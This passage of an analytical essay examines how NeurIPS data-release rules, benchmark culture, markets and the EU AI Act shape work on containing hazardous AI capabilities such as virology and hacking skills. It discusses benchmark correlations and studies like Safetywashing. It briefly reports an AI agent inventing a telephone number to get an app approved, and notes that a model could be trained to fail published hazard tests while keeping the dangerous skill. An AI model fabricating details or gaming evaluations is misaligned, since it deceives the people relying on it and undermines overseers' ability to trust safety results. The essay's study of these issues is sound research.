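The track's rules on data are much stricter. Reviewers must be able to access a new dataset from the day of submission without asking the authors personally, and the authors must make it public by the deadline for the final version. If they don't, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings. It also recommends open licences, and for sensitive data a licence that is "as open as possible given the constraints".

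The one exception is that authors may put data behind a credential check when the public good requires it, as with medical records. They must use an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, gives access quickly and will continue for many years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, an archive of medical data whose users must first learn how to handle data about human subjects. In its guidance for authors, NeurIPS calls this "an exceptional measure", and anyone who uses it to restrict data for other reasons risks rejection without review.

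Suppose a team has written 300 questions, with expert answers, about what goes wrong when people grow a dangerous virus in the laboratory. A developer could use the test to find out whether its model can coach a beginner, but the beginner could use the answers too. The team shouldn't publish the questions as they stand, and the exception does not fit them well. PhysioNet mostly has to guard against carelessness, which training can reduce. The virology team has to worry that the wrong person will apply, and a quick procedure open to much of the public is not good at catching that person. A slow check of each applicant's employer and purpose would suit the risk better, but it would probably fail the conditions.

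The team has other options. It can hold back some of the questions, which NeurIPS allows as a guard against leaks into training data, but the public part must then be the paper's main contribution. It can write safer questions and hope that models' scores on them track their scores on the dangerous ones. Or it can submit an analysis of testing methods that introduces no new data, and the track does not require code for such work if reviewers can judge the claims without it. In each case the team gets credit for something other than the test that developers most need. The main track only encourages authors to link to their data, and accepts a justification when they can't, but NeurIPS steers papers mainly about evaluation towards the other track.

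NeurIPS addresses hazards to some extent. Authors must describe the risks of misuse in the machine-readable file that accompanies a dataset. The reviewers' instructions give the example of a child-safety test that seems to lack proper access controls, and advise referring it to an ethics reviewer. So a reviewer can object that a dataset is too open. But medical records and child safety offer limited guidance on biological weapons, where even qualified users may be a source of risk.

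In its 2026 call for competitions, NeurIPS states that competition data "must be freely available" and mentions no exception. Organisers also have to address the risks of their task and data, so the committee would presumably turn down a contest built on real weapons questions. A contest that scores how well models forget can comply by using harmless material, though success there may not carry over to hazardous material. The rule is reasonable because secret or expensive data would favour rich laboratories, and NeurIPS asks organisers to level the playing field for groups with fewer resources.

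### What ethics review can do

Ethics reviewers have little power to correct for this by crediting authors who hold something back. The NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers describes the main review as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers. Ethics reviewers advise, mainly on papers that the main reviewers have flagged. The programme committee can reject a paper for gross violations of the code of ethics, but it rarely does, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

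Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. They should also make code, weights and settings accessible, so that outsiders can scrutinise the work. These requirements conflict for a researcher with a dangerous model, who is expected to meet both. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal, but that rule doesn't cover a general model that is good at virology.

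Authors also fill in a checklist, which asks about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. *KaliBench* (2026) answered yes to this question and referred readers to release precautions in an ethical statement. The benchmark tests how well models use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and it supplies automatically checkable rewards, which developers could use to train the same skill by reinforcement learning. The guidelines ask only for a "best faith effort", and NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering no to some of the checklist's questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. The checklist usefully gets authors to think about misuse, but a team that contains a hazard well gains no obvious advantage over one that only describes its precautions competently.

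### Earlier experiments with restraint

GPT-2 is the best-known case of a developer holding back a language model. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model and its benchmark records, and also said that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version, because it was worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out the case for release. Its author thought that side of the debate had so far received little thoughtful input, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI was wrong.

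By May OpenAI had replaced the refusal with a "staged release". According to MIT Technology Review, the first published version was 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next was roughly a quarter. A version about half the size followed in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, universities studied the model. OpenAI mentions work on bias at the University of Oregon and on detecting the model's output at the University of Texas at Austin, and it left open changing the schedule in response to a partner's findings. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, found "minimal evidence of misuse". According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the company knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

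It is hard to draw a lesson about danger from this, because the delay may have prevented misuse or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The lesson about credit is clearer, because OpenAI announced its records but withheld the weights, and does not seem to have lost recognition for it. A company can apparently get credit for breadth while limiting access. But OpenAI removed nothing from the model, and the five replications suggest that its control over the capability would have been short-lived whatever it decided.

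In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 per cent of the papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement did not apply. The rate was 25 per cent among theory papers and 1 per cent among papers on social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms, which is unsurprising when the people who decide on acceptance will also read the statement.

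The statements also suggest which harms researchers had in mind. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 and found concerns such as privacy, labour, the environment and robustness. These are real concerns, but a researcher can discuss all of them without asking whether the work would help someone build a weapon.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with the checklist after a year. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found discussions of societal impact in 32.9 per cent of the 2021 papers and read 231 of these papers closely. In 36 per cent of those 231, the authors discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had now asked about harms. In 11 per cent they proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in 5 papers,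 or about 2 per cent, they had carried one out.

The rule clearly affected what people wrote. About 90 per cent of papers had a real statement when NeurIPS required one, and a third had one when it didn't. In the older sample of Birhane and colleagues, only 2 per cent of papers mentioned harm at all. The samples and methods differ, so only the large differences are informative. There is far less evidence that the rule affected what people built, and Ashurst and colleagues conclude that authors had little incentive to engage deeply. Their conclusion is a reason to doubt that a disclosure rule alone would produce much work on containment.

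### Who gains from publication

Whether openness hinders efforts to restrict hazardous AI capabilities depends on who would use the published knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) argues that publishing can help attackers misuse a technology and also help defenders guard against it. The balance depends, among other things, on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would discover the same thing anyway.

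Computer security has a long tradition of disclosing software flaws, and people in AI often borrow its conclusions. The case for disclosure is good with software because a company that knows about a flaw can write a patch and send it to users, often within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way. If a published method helps people make convincing fake text, there may be no patch to send. A method that helps someone grow a virus is worse in this respect, because vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

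Independent discovery matters just as much. Suppose attackers have an 80 per cent chance of obtaining some knowledge without the paper. Publishing it then accounts for only a fifth of the expected harm, but if their chance is 10 per cent, it accounts for nine tenths. GPT-2, with its five replications, was probably closer to the first case. Expert answers about handling a virus, which may take dozens of specialists to write, are probably closer to the second. The benefits of publishing must be reduced in the same way, since defenders might also have found the knowledge without help.

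Openness is useful even in safety research. Shibaev and colleagues could test the tuned coding models on other tasks because the developers had published the weights. If the developers had published only scores, the claims of broad ability would have been much harder to check. Outsiders also need to be able to check safety claims. A developer that says it has removed a hazardous capability has an interest in being believed, and outsiders may find a way to restore the capability.

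Wider participation is the other main argument. Ashurst and colleagues report that 67 per cent of papers at NeurIPS in 2020 had an author at a North American institution, and three papers had an author at an African one. More than 28 per cent had an author from Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT or Berkeley. If access to a hazard test depended on reputation and personal contacts, these institutions would probably get it first, and researchers elsewhere would have to rely on their reports.

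Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, try to keep these advantages without publishing everything. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a company may report that its model gave testers no dangerous help with biological weapons, but withhold the test procedure and the threshold for danger. They propose three levels of disclosure. Authors would normally publish everything that others need to repeat the evaluation. If that were too risky, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the public would get a summary. If even confidential review were impossible, authors could mention the result as context but couldn't use it to claim that a model is safe enough to release.

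The middle level would suit the imaginary virology team much better than the current rules, because its paper could count as strong evidence even if the questions stayed private. The Association for Computing Machinery already makes a similar distinction, with different badges for research materials that the public can download and those that reviewers have examined. The strictest level is less helpful. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that some material, such as live tests of help with biological or chemical weapons, may be too sensitive even for confidential review, and that a paper which depends on it is unsuitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper. That is scientifically defensible, since nobody could check the result, but it means that the makers of some of the most dangerous tests would get the least academic credit, even under a scheme designed with secrecy in mind.

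### Two hazard tests and their release

Nathaniel Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark in 2024. Anyone can download its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as background that a weapon-maker would need, and the team filtered out sensitive information before release. But researchers had to request access to the biology papers that the team had collected as material for a model to forget.

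The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to the real hazard. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover how to solve practical problems in virology laboratories, including know-how that textbooks leave out. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent on the test. Götting and colleagues did not publish the full set of questions, but they share it with selected developers and researchers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote both papers, so the difference in policy probably reflects the material more than anyone's general attitude to openness.

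WMDP fits the publication system well. It appeared at ICML, and because any laboratory can run it, it became a standard test for methods meant to remove knowledge from models. But it measures the hazard indirectly. In the original paper, GPT-4 answered about 82 per cent of the biology questions correctly, but correct answers about background facts don't show that a model could rescue a failed experiment. A developer could also train a model to fail the published questions while leaving the dangerous skill largely intact.

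The virology test avoids much of that, because developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen, and it measures something nearer to what a weapon-maker would need. But most researchers can't run it, so they are less likely to build on it or cite it. Much of what the public knows about current models' results comes from developers' own documents, and outsiders have to take those scores largely on trust. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose could check the scores without releasing any questions, but NeurIPS doesn't have one.

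## How much do research incentives shape what gets built?

AI companies earn their money from customers, so if customers want models that can do many things, companies will build them regardless of what conferences such as NeurIPS reward. New publication rules would then do little to restrict hazardous capabilities. Anyone who thinks that research incentives matter has to explain how they affect commercial models.

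Benchmarks could shape what gets built in three ways. Researchers may choose problems that have a benchmark, because progress on them is easy to show. Companies may advertise with benchmark scores, which gives them a reason to build models that score well. Developers may also train models on benchmark tasks or close copies of them.

### Choosing problems that have a score

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the custom of judging methods on shared data back to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Each group tested its method on its own examples, so nobody could tell whose was best. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4 per cent accuracy scored 19.6 per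 cent on the new set. Other laboratories soon asked for copies. Highleyman warned that the collection was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard, but researchers came to judge methods by it.

Orr and Kang trace this history through government contests in the 1980s and the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for the best recommendation algorithm. They compare the field that emerged to a sport, in which people compete for recognition under standard rules. Their account makes it plausible that benchmarks steer research, but we can't tell from it how many people would have worked on something else without them.

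Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how closely researchers crowd around the same datasets. They took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from Papers With Code, an online catalogue, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use the same statistic for income inequality. If researchers on a task use n datasets, and dataset i appears xᵢ times, then

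G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiply this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if every dataset is equally popular and 1 if everyone uses the same one. For example, four datasets with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses give 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020.

After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was not clear in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also borrowed heavily from other fields' datasets, and only 7.49 per cent of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose.

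These findings are associations, so they don't establish why a dataset is popular. It may help people publish, it may be good, or it may have been so expensive to make that nobody has made another. Koch and colleagues suggest that the institutions behind popular datasets can shape the field's agenda, but they say that testing this was beyond their study. Heavy use of a few datasets also doesn't show that researchers prefer broad transfer, since many researchers can use the same test of one narrow skill.

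Interviews can get closer to people's reasons. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and one researcher read all the transcripts for recurring themes.

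Seven of the eight interviewees relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a language model. Those who looked at rankings used them to narrow the options before running their own tests, and one called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards. In their own count of themes, they found both distrust and use in six interviews, and the use of rankings as a filter in only three.

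The answers about publication are more relevant to credit. All three language researchers said reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models, while nobody in the other fields reported such pressure. One participant said reviewers had asked why the team hadn't used larger models, which it couldn't afford. But one of the language researchers looked for topics that leaderboards covered badly, because novel work was easier there. Eight participants are enough to show that the pressure exists in some places, but too few to show how common it is or how often it changes what someone studies.

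In *Position*, an ICML opinion paper, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers treat scale and complexity as signs of depth, so simple experiments that isolate one mechanism have trouble getting attention. If so, a small, careful study of how to remove a capability could be overlooked for reasons unrelated to its subject. The paper offers no data on this, though the participant who couldn't afford larger models is an example.

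### A contest designed by a customer

The benchmark system began partly as a way to serve a customer, which counts against the objection's assumption that credit and markets are rivals. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the system's history from interviews, archives and publication trends. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to know what the money was buying. He proposed a contest in which the grant would go to whoever transcribed the most words correctly from recordings they had not heard before, and everyone had to share their methods.

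In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. A year later, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively. Koch and Peterson argue that DARPA had changed what counted as progress. Researchers who had been arguing about theories of intelligence now competed to raise accuracy on tasks with military or commercial uses. The contests rewarded systems for handling new examples of the same task, not for transferring to different tasks.

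The same system later helped neural networks become dominant. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for different methods from 1993 to 2018, and found that work on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013, the year after the famous ImageNet result, while work on the main alternatives stagnated. They attribute this partly to caution. If a paper needs a top score to be accepted, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

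But graphics processors, huge datasets and corporate money arrived at about the same time, and Koch and Peterson say all of them contributed. A single history can't separate their effects. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same period and also draws on interviews and archives, describes how benchmarks and neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled, and the networks' opacity made it harder for researchers to judge them in any other way.

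*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the complaint that benchmarks serve the aims of industry, but calls their success in driving progress undeniable. If that is right, the choice of what to measure matters, because benchmarks can speed up work on whatever they measure.

### Scores as advertising

Companies now announce most of their results in press releases and blog posts. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of those benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one release. They conclude that companies use benchmark tables more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison.

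A company with 231 tests to choose from can finish its model first and then look for the ones on which it does well. This weakens the idea that advertising forces companies to chase particular scores. The pressure is probably greater for the few tests that many companies report, such as GPQA Diamond, because customers and rivals would notice a missing score.

The benchmarks that companies highlight also suggest that they are not just responding to customers. Four of the 15 highlighted most often consist entirely of problems from mathematics competitions for school pupils, which very few businesses need solved. Companies may see these problems as a sign of general reasoning ability, and the answers are easy to mark, but both reasons come from research culture at least as much as from sales.

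None of the 15 was designed to test a hazardous capability, and none rewards a model for lacking one. A table in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) shows which benchmarks from the study's sample appeared in eleven recent releases. Eight of the releases reported scores on MMLU or its harder successor, and one, xAI's Grok 4.1, reported a score on the weapons-knowledge test WMDP. Developers also run hazard tests outside the sample and often publish the results in model cards, which Baack and colleagues left out. So companies test for hazards but rarely use the results to sell a model.

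Researchers in turn take cues from the companies' tables. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checked benchmarks for errors, selecting those that at least two of five developers had cited in their release reports. This is a sensible way to find influential tests, but it lets marketing decisions influence which tests academics study. Companies also write many of the tests. According to Baack and colleagues, 43.9 per cent of the highlighted benchmarks' authors worked in industry, compared with 39 per cent in academia. For tests published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, the industry share of authors was 64.5 per cent.

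### How a test becomes training

The most direct link between benchmarks and models is training itself. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe it briefly, as one reason why benchmarks can exaggerate what models can do. With some detail filled in, it works like this:

1. Someone who builds an automatically graded benchmark has to specify each task exactly. A coding task might consist of a broken program, an instruction to repair it, and a set of checks that pass only if the repair works.
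2. A developer can use the same kind of package for reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, the checks mark each attempt, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to a pass more likely.
3. The same software often serves both purposes. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for this kind of training.
4. A careful developer keeps the benchmark's own tasks out of training but uses others that closely resemble them. The score rises, even if the model has not improved at less similar work.
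5. When the best models approach full marks, researchers publish a harder version, and developers have a new target. SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench all acquired successors within about two years.

Kapoor and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. The tuning experiment by Shibaev and colleagues gives good causal evidence for part of the process, because training on a coding task always raised the score on that task. But nobody has shown how often a developer picks a training task because a benchmark exists. Customers might have wanted the skill anyway, and they certainly want software that repairs programs.

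The motive to score well on benchmarks sometimes conflicts with the motive to serve customers. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice medical exam on which a model gains points by always guessing. A doctor using the model would rather get "I don't know" than a guess, so a developer who trains it for the exam makes the product worse for the doctor.

Their own experiment shows what an automatic check can miss. They asked an AI agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. When a form asked for a telephone number, the agent made one up, and Apple approved the app anyway. A check based only on whether the app was published would have recorded a success and, in training, would have rewarded the agent for making up the number.

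This kind of training could also spread hazardous capabilities, since developers can train on a security benchmark such as KaliBench. This risk is greater for hacking than for biology, because a computer can check whether an exploit works but can't easily check whether a virus grew in a laboratory.

### The case for markets

The app also shows why customers pay for generality. The agent had to write code, draft a privacy policy and put it online, use a web browser, and fill in Apple's forms. This took about 45 minutes and cost 25 dollars, although checking for Apple's decision over the next ten days cost about 975 dollars more. A customer who bought a separate model for each step would have to connect them and deal with any mistakes in between.

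Different customers also want different things. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts on LMArena into 53 topics, including game development, cooking, law and religion. Any one person may want help with only some of these, but a company that hopes to serve all these people has a reason to build one model that handles every topic.

The reason is mostly cost. Suppose that ten industries would each pay 100 million dollars for a suitable model, and that one general model serving them all would cost 500 million to train. The general model would make a profit of 500 million. Ten specialised models would be more profitable only if they cost less than 50 million each. These numbers are invented, but cost favours a general model whenever the same training helps with many jobs.

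Koch and Peterson add that large companies prefer predictable returns. A senior scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest way to make progress because some improvement was guaranteed, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Companies can also outspend public funders. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least 20 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent a little over 6 billion.

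Academic rules can affect only the work that researchers submit. Koch and Peterson note that leading corporate labs such as OpenAI submit papers to conferences only occasionally. A reform at NeurIPS would not affect a training method that a company keeps secret.

Even so, secrecy doesn't cut companies off from academic credit. They hire people who trained at universities, often on problems and datasets that companies supplied. Many developers also still give their models away. Of the 139 models in Baack and colleagues' sample, 104 had open weights. A developer may earn money indirectly from such a model, for example by running it for customers, but reputation is probably a larger part of the return than for a model available only to paying users. Containing a hazardous capability in an open-weight model depends mostly on removing it, so research credit may have the most influence on the models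 where penalizing removal does the most harm.

The evidence suggests that commercial demand is the main reason companies build general models, and that they would keep building them even if academic credit went to different work. Research incentives have more influence on which abilities improve first and on whether anyone learns how to remove the dangerous ones. Customers who want a capable assistant have little reason to pay for research on removing abilities.

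### Is there any pressure for narrower systems?

Price is the most obvious source of such pressure. A company that sorts a million invoices a day doesn't need a model that can also answer chemistry questions, and a small specialised model can do the job with far less computing power. Cost matters to researchers too. Five of the eight people whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed considered it when choosing a model, and seven wanted leaderboards to show prices.

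This pressure is weaker than it looks, because small general models are also cheap. Developers also often make a specialised model by tuning a broader one, so demand for specialised models can support further work on general ones. The coding models in Shibaev and colleagues' study were made this way. A low price also doesn't imply that a model's hazardous capabilities are restricted, since customers who buy a cheap coding model want it to be good at code and have no particular reason to want it to be bad at hacking.

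The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that makes generality itself a reason to regulate. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since August 2025, companies that put such a model on the European market have had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

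The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

None of these duties apply to narrow models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a model that transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took a great deal of computing power. A narrow model may still face other rules, because the Act also regulates particular uses. For instance, the Act treats a program that only ranks job applicants as high-risk.

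For a leading developer, the duties probably cost too little to outweigh the revenue from a general model. They are more likely to matter to a small company that could build either a general or a narrow model, though it is unclear whether any company has kept a model narrow because of them.

The definition also gives developers little reward for removing a hazardous capability. A model that can write software, translate and answer legal questions is still general after its developer deletes its ability to write exploits. In the systemic-risk class, the deletion could count as reducing risk, and a developer may also argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception to the presumption. But membership of the class depends mainly on how the model's capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models, so a strong model would probably stay in the class after losing one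 hazardous ability.

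## Do hazardous capabilities rise with general ones?

Customers and leaderboards both push developers towards general models. This is a problem for safety only if the broad transfer they reward also raises hazardous capabilities. The evidence on whether it does comes from statistics on how scores on different tests rise together, and from a few models whose hacking ability was surprisingly high or low for their general capability.

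### One component in many benchmarks

Principal component analysis summarises a large table with a few numbers. Suppose the table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, then finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible across models. That sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

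The more the benchmarks agree about which models are better, the more of the variation the first component captures. In the simplest case, with k benchmarks and the same correlation r between every pair, it captures

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The first component explains 10 per cent of the variance in ten uncorrelated benchmarks, and 55 per cent if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. A large first component therefore means little more than that the benchmarks are correlated.

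Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on tasks ranging from science questions to software repair. Epoch AI also ran the method on random data of the same shape to see how large a component can get by chance. Of the remaining components, only the second was borderline distinguishable from noise.

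That second component gave high weights to tests where an agent does office work or operates a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and several OpenAI models at the other, hence the nickname "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks Anthropic built its models this way on purpose, because it focused on agentic coding.

Epoch AI did not have every model's score on every benchmark, so it estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. This may make the models' profiles look more alike than they are, but a simpler comparison gives a similar result. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation between benchmarks of 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds (its notes reverse the last two figures in one place).

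Comparing models of different ages inflates such numbers, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, estimated how much this matters, using a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from July 2026. On the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance. (The average correlation was 0.79, from which the formula above predicts 81 per cent.) In a factor analysis, a related method, the leading factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor, and adjusting for date cut the factor's share by 14.9 points. So the general factor partly reflects when each model came out, but most of it remains after the adjustment.

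Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one when Zhu used linear methods, but one factor did better with decision trees. The linear result agrees with Ho and colleagues' view that one number cannot fully describe a model's ability.

The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that on four common tests the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among models since September 2024, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. But the later group has only four models, too few to establish a trend, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variance across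 156 models.

### The deep world and the contingent world

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would both produce these statistics. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by increasing that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the rest. Models still improve at everything because customers want many skills and developers pay for each of them.

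In the contingent world, suppose one developer has twice another's budget and both spread their money evenly over twenty skills. The richer developer's model scores higher on all twenty tests, so every test ranks the two models the same way, even though work on one skill never helped another. In the deep world, the richer developer's model also scores higher on all twenty tests, because the extra money improves the single ability underlying them. The scores alone therefore can't show which world we are in.

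The two worlds would produce different results if the richer developer stopped paying for one of the twenty skills. The model would lose only that skill in the contingent world but keep all twenty in the deep one. Developers rarely drop a skill that customers want, so the public record contains few such cases. Correlations describe the models developers chose to build, while the dispute over hazardous capabilities is about models they could have built instead.

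If the link between general ability and hacking ability is deep, any developer who makes a better general model also makes one that is better at hacking. If the link is contingent on training, a developer can avoid this by not training the model to hack.

Psychologists have argued about the same problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it, which is not. Godfrey Thomson proposed one alternative in 1916: each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests draw on overlapping sets of them. Epoch AI's two worlds leave out this possibility, which may be the best description of hacking. Someone who writes an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program uses memory and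 test guesses about why it crashed, as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. Other hacking skills, such as getting around a browser's defences, have little use elsewhere. If abilities overlap in this way, general training would give a model some of the ability to hack, and experiments would be needed to measure how much.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness, the distinctive skill profile of Anthropic's models, as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, in which abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Anthropic's models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics until someone worked on it. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, which would be wasteful if improving some skills improved all the others. The coding models that got better at one benchmark and worse at closely related tasks also fit the contingent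 world. But Moonshot found that training an earlier Kimi model on visual tasks raised its scores on text exams, which should not happen if abilities are separate.

A better test would use a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for. If general ability predicted the scores, that would be evidence for the deep world. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

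### Safety tests that measure general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of these correlations, included hazardous capabilities. It examined whether tests labeled as safety tests measure anything besides general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

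Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks, such as MMLU, and extracted the first principal component, which captured 70.8 per cent of the variance. They used each model's position on that component as its capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each of a range of safety benchmarks, with every scale set so that higher meant safer. They treated any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

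| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
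| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, chemistry | lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.81 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biology | lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The formula used to score a property could affect the correlation as much as the property being measured. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another measure of the same property had a correlation of 0.20.

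The last three rows are the most relevant. On WMDP, the public quiz on weapons-related knowledge, a correct answer lowers the safety score. The strong negative correlations therefore mean that models with more general capability tended to answer more of the questions correctly. This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge rose with general capability among the chat models of early 2024.

However, the format of the tests may account for part of the correlation, because WMDP and most of the twelve tests used to define general capability are multiple-choice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

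Newer scores suggest that specialising a model doesn't remove much of this knowledge. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), two general open models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, each answered about 86 per cent of the biology questions correctly. Two open models built for programming, Qwen3-Coder and CWM, scored 83 and 78 per cent. The gap was wider in chemistry, where the general models scored 77 and 73 per cent and the coding models 66 and 65. Programming doesn't require knowledge of pathogens, but the coding models still had most of the general models' knowledge, presumably because their developers trained them on much of the same web text.

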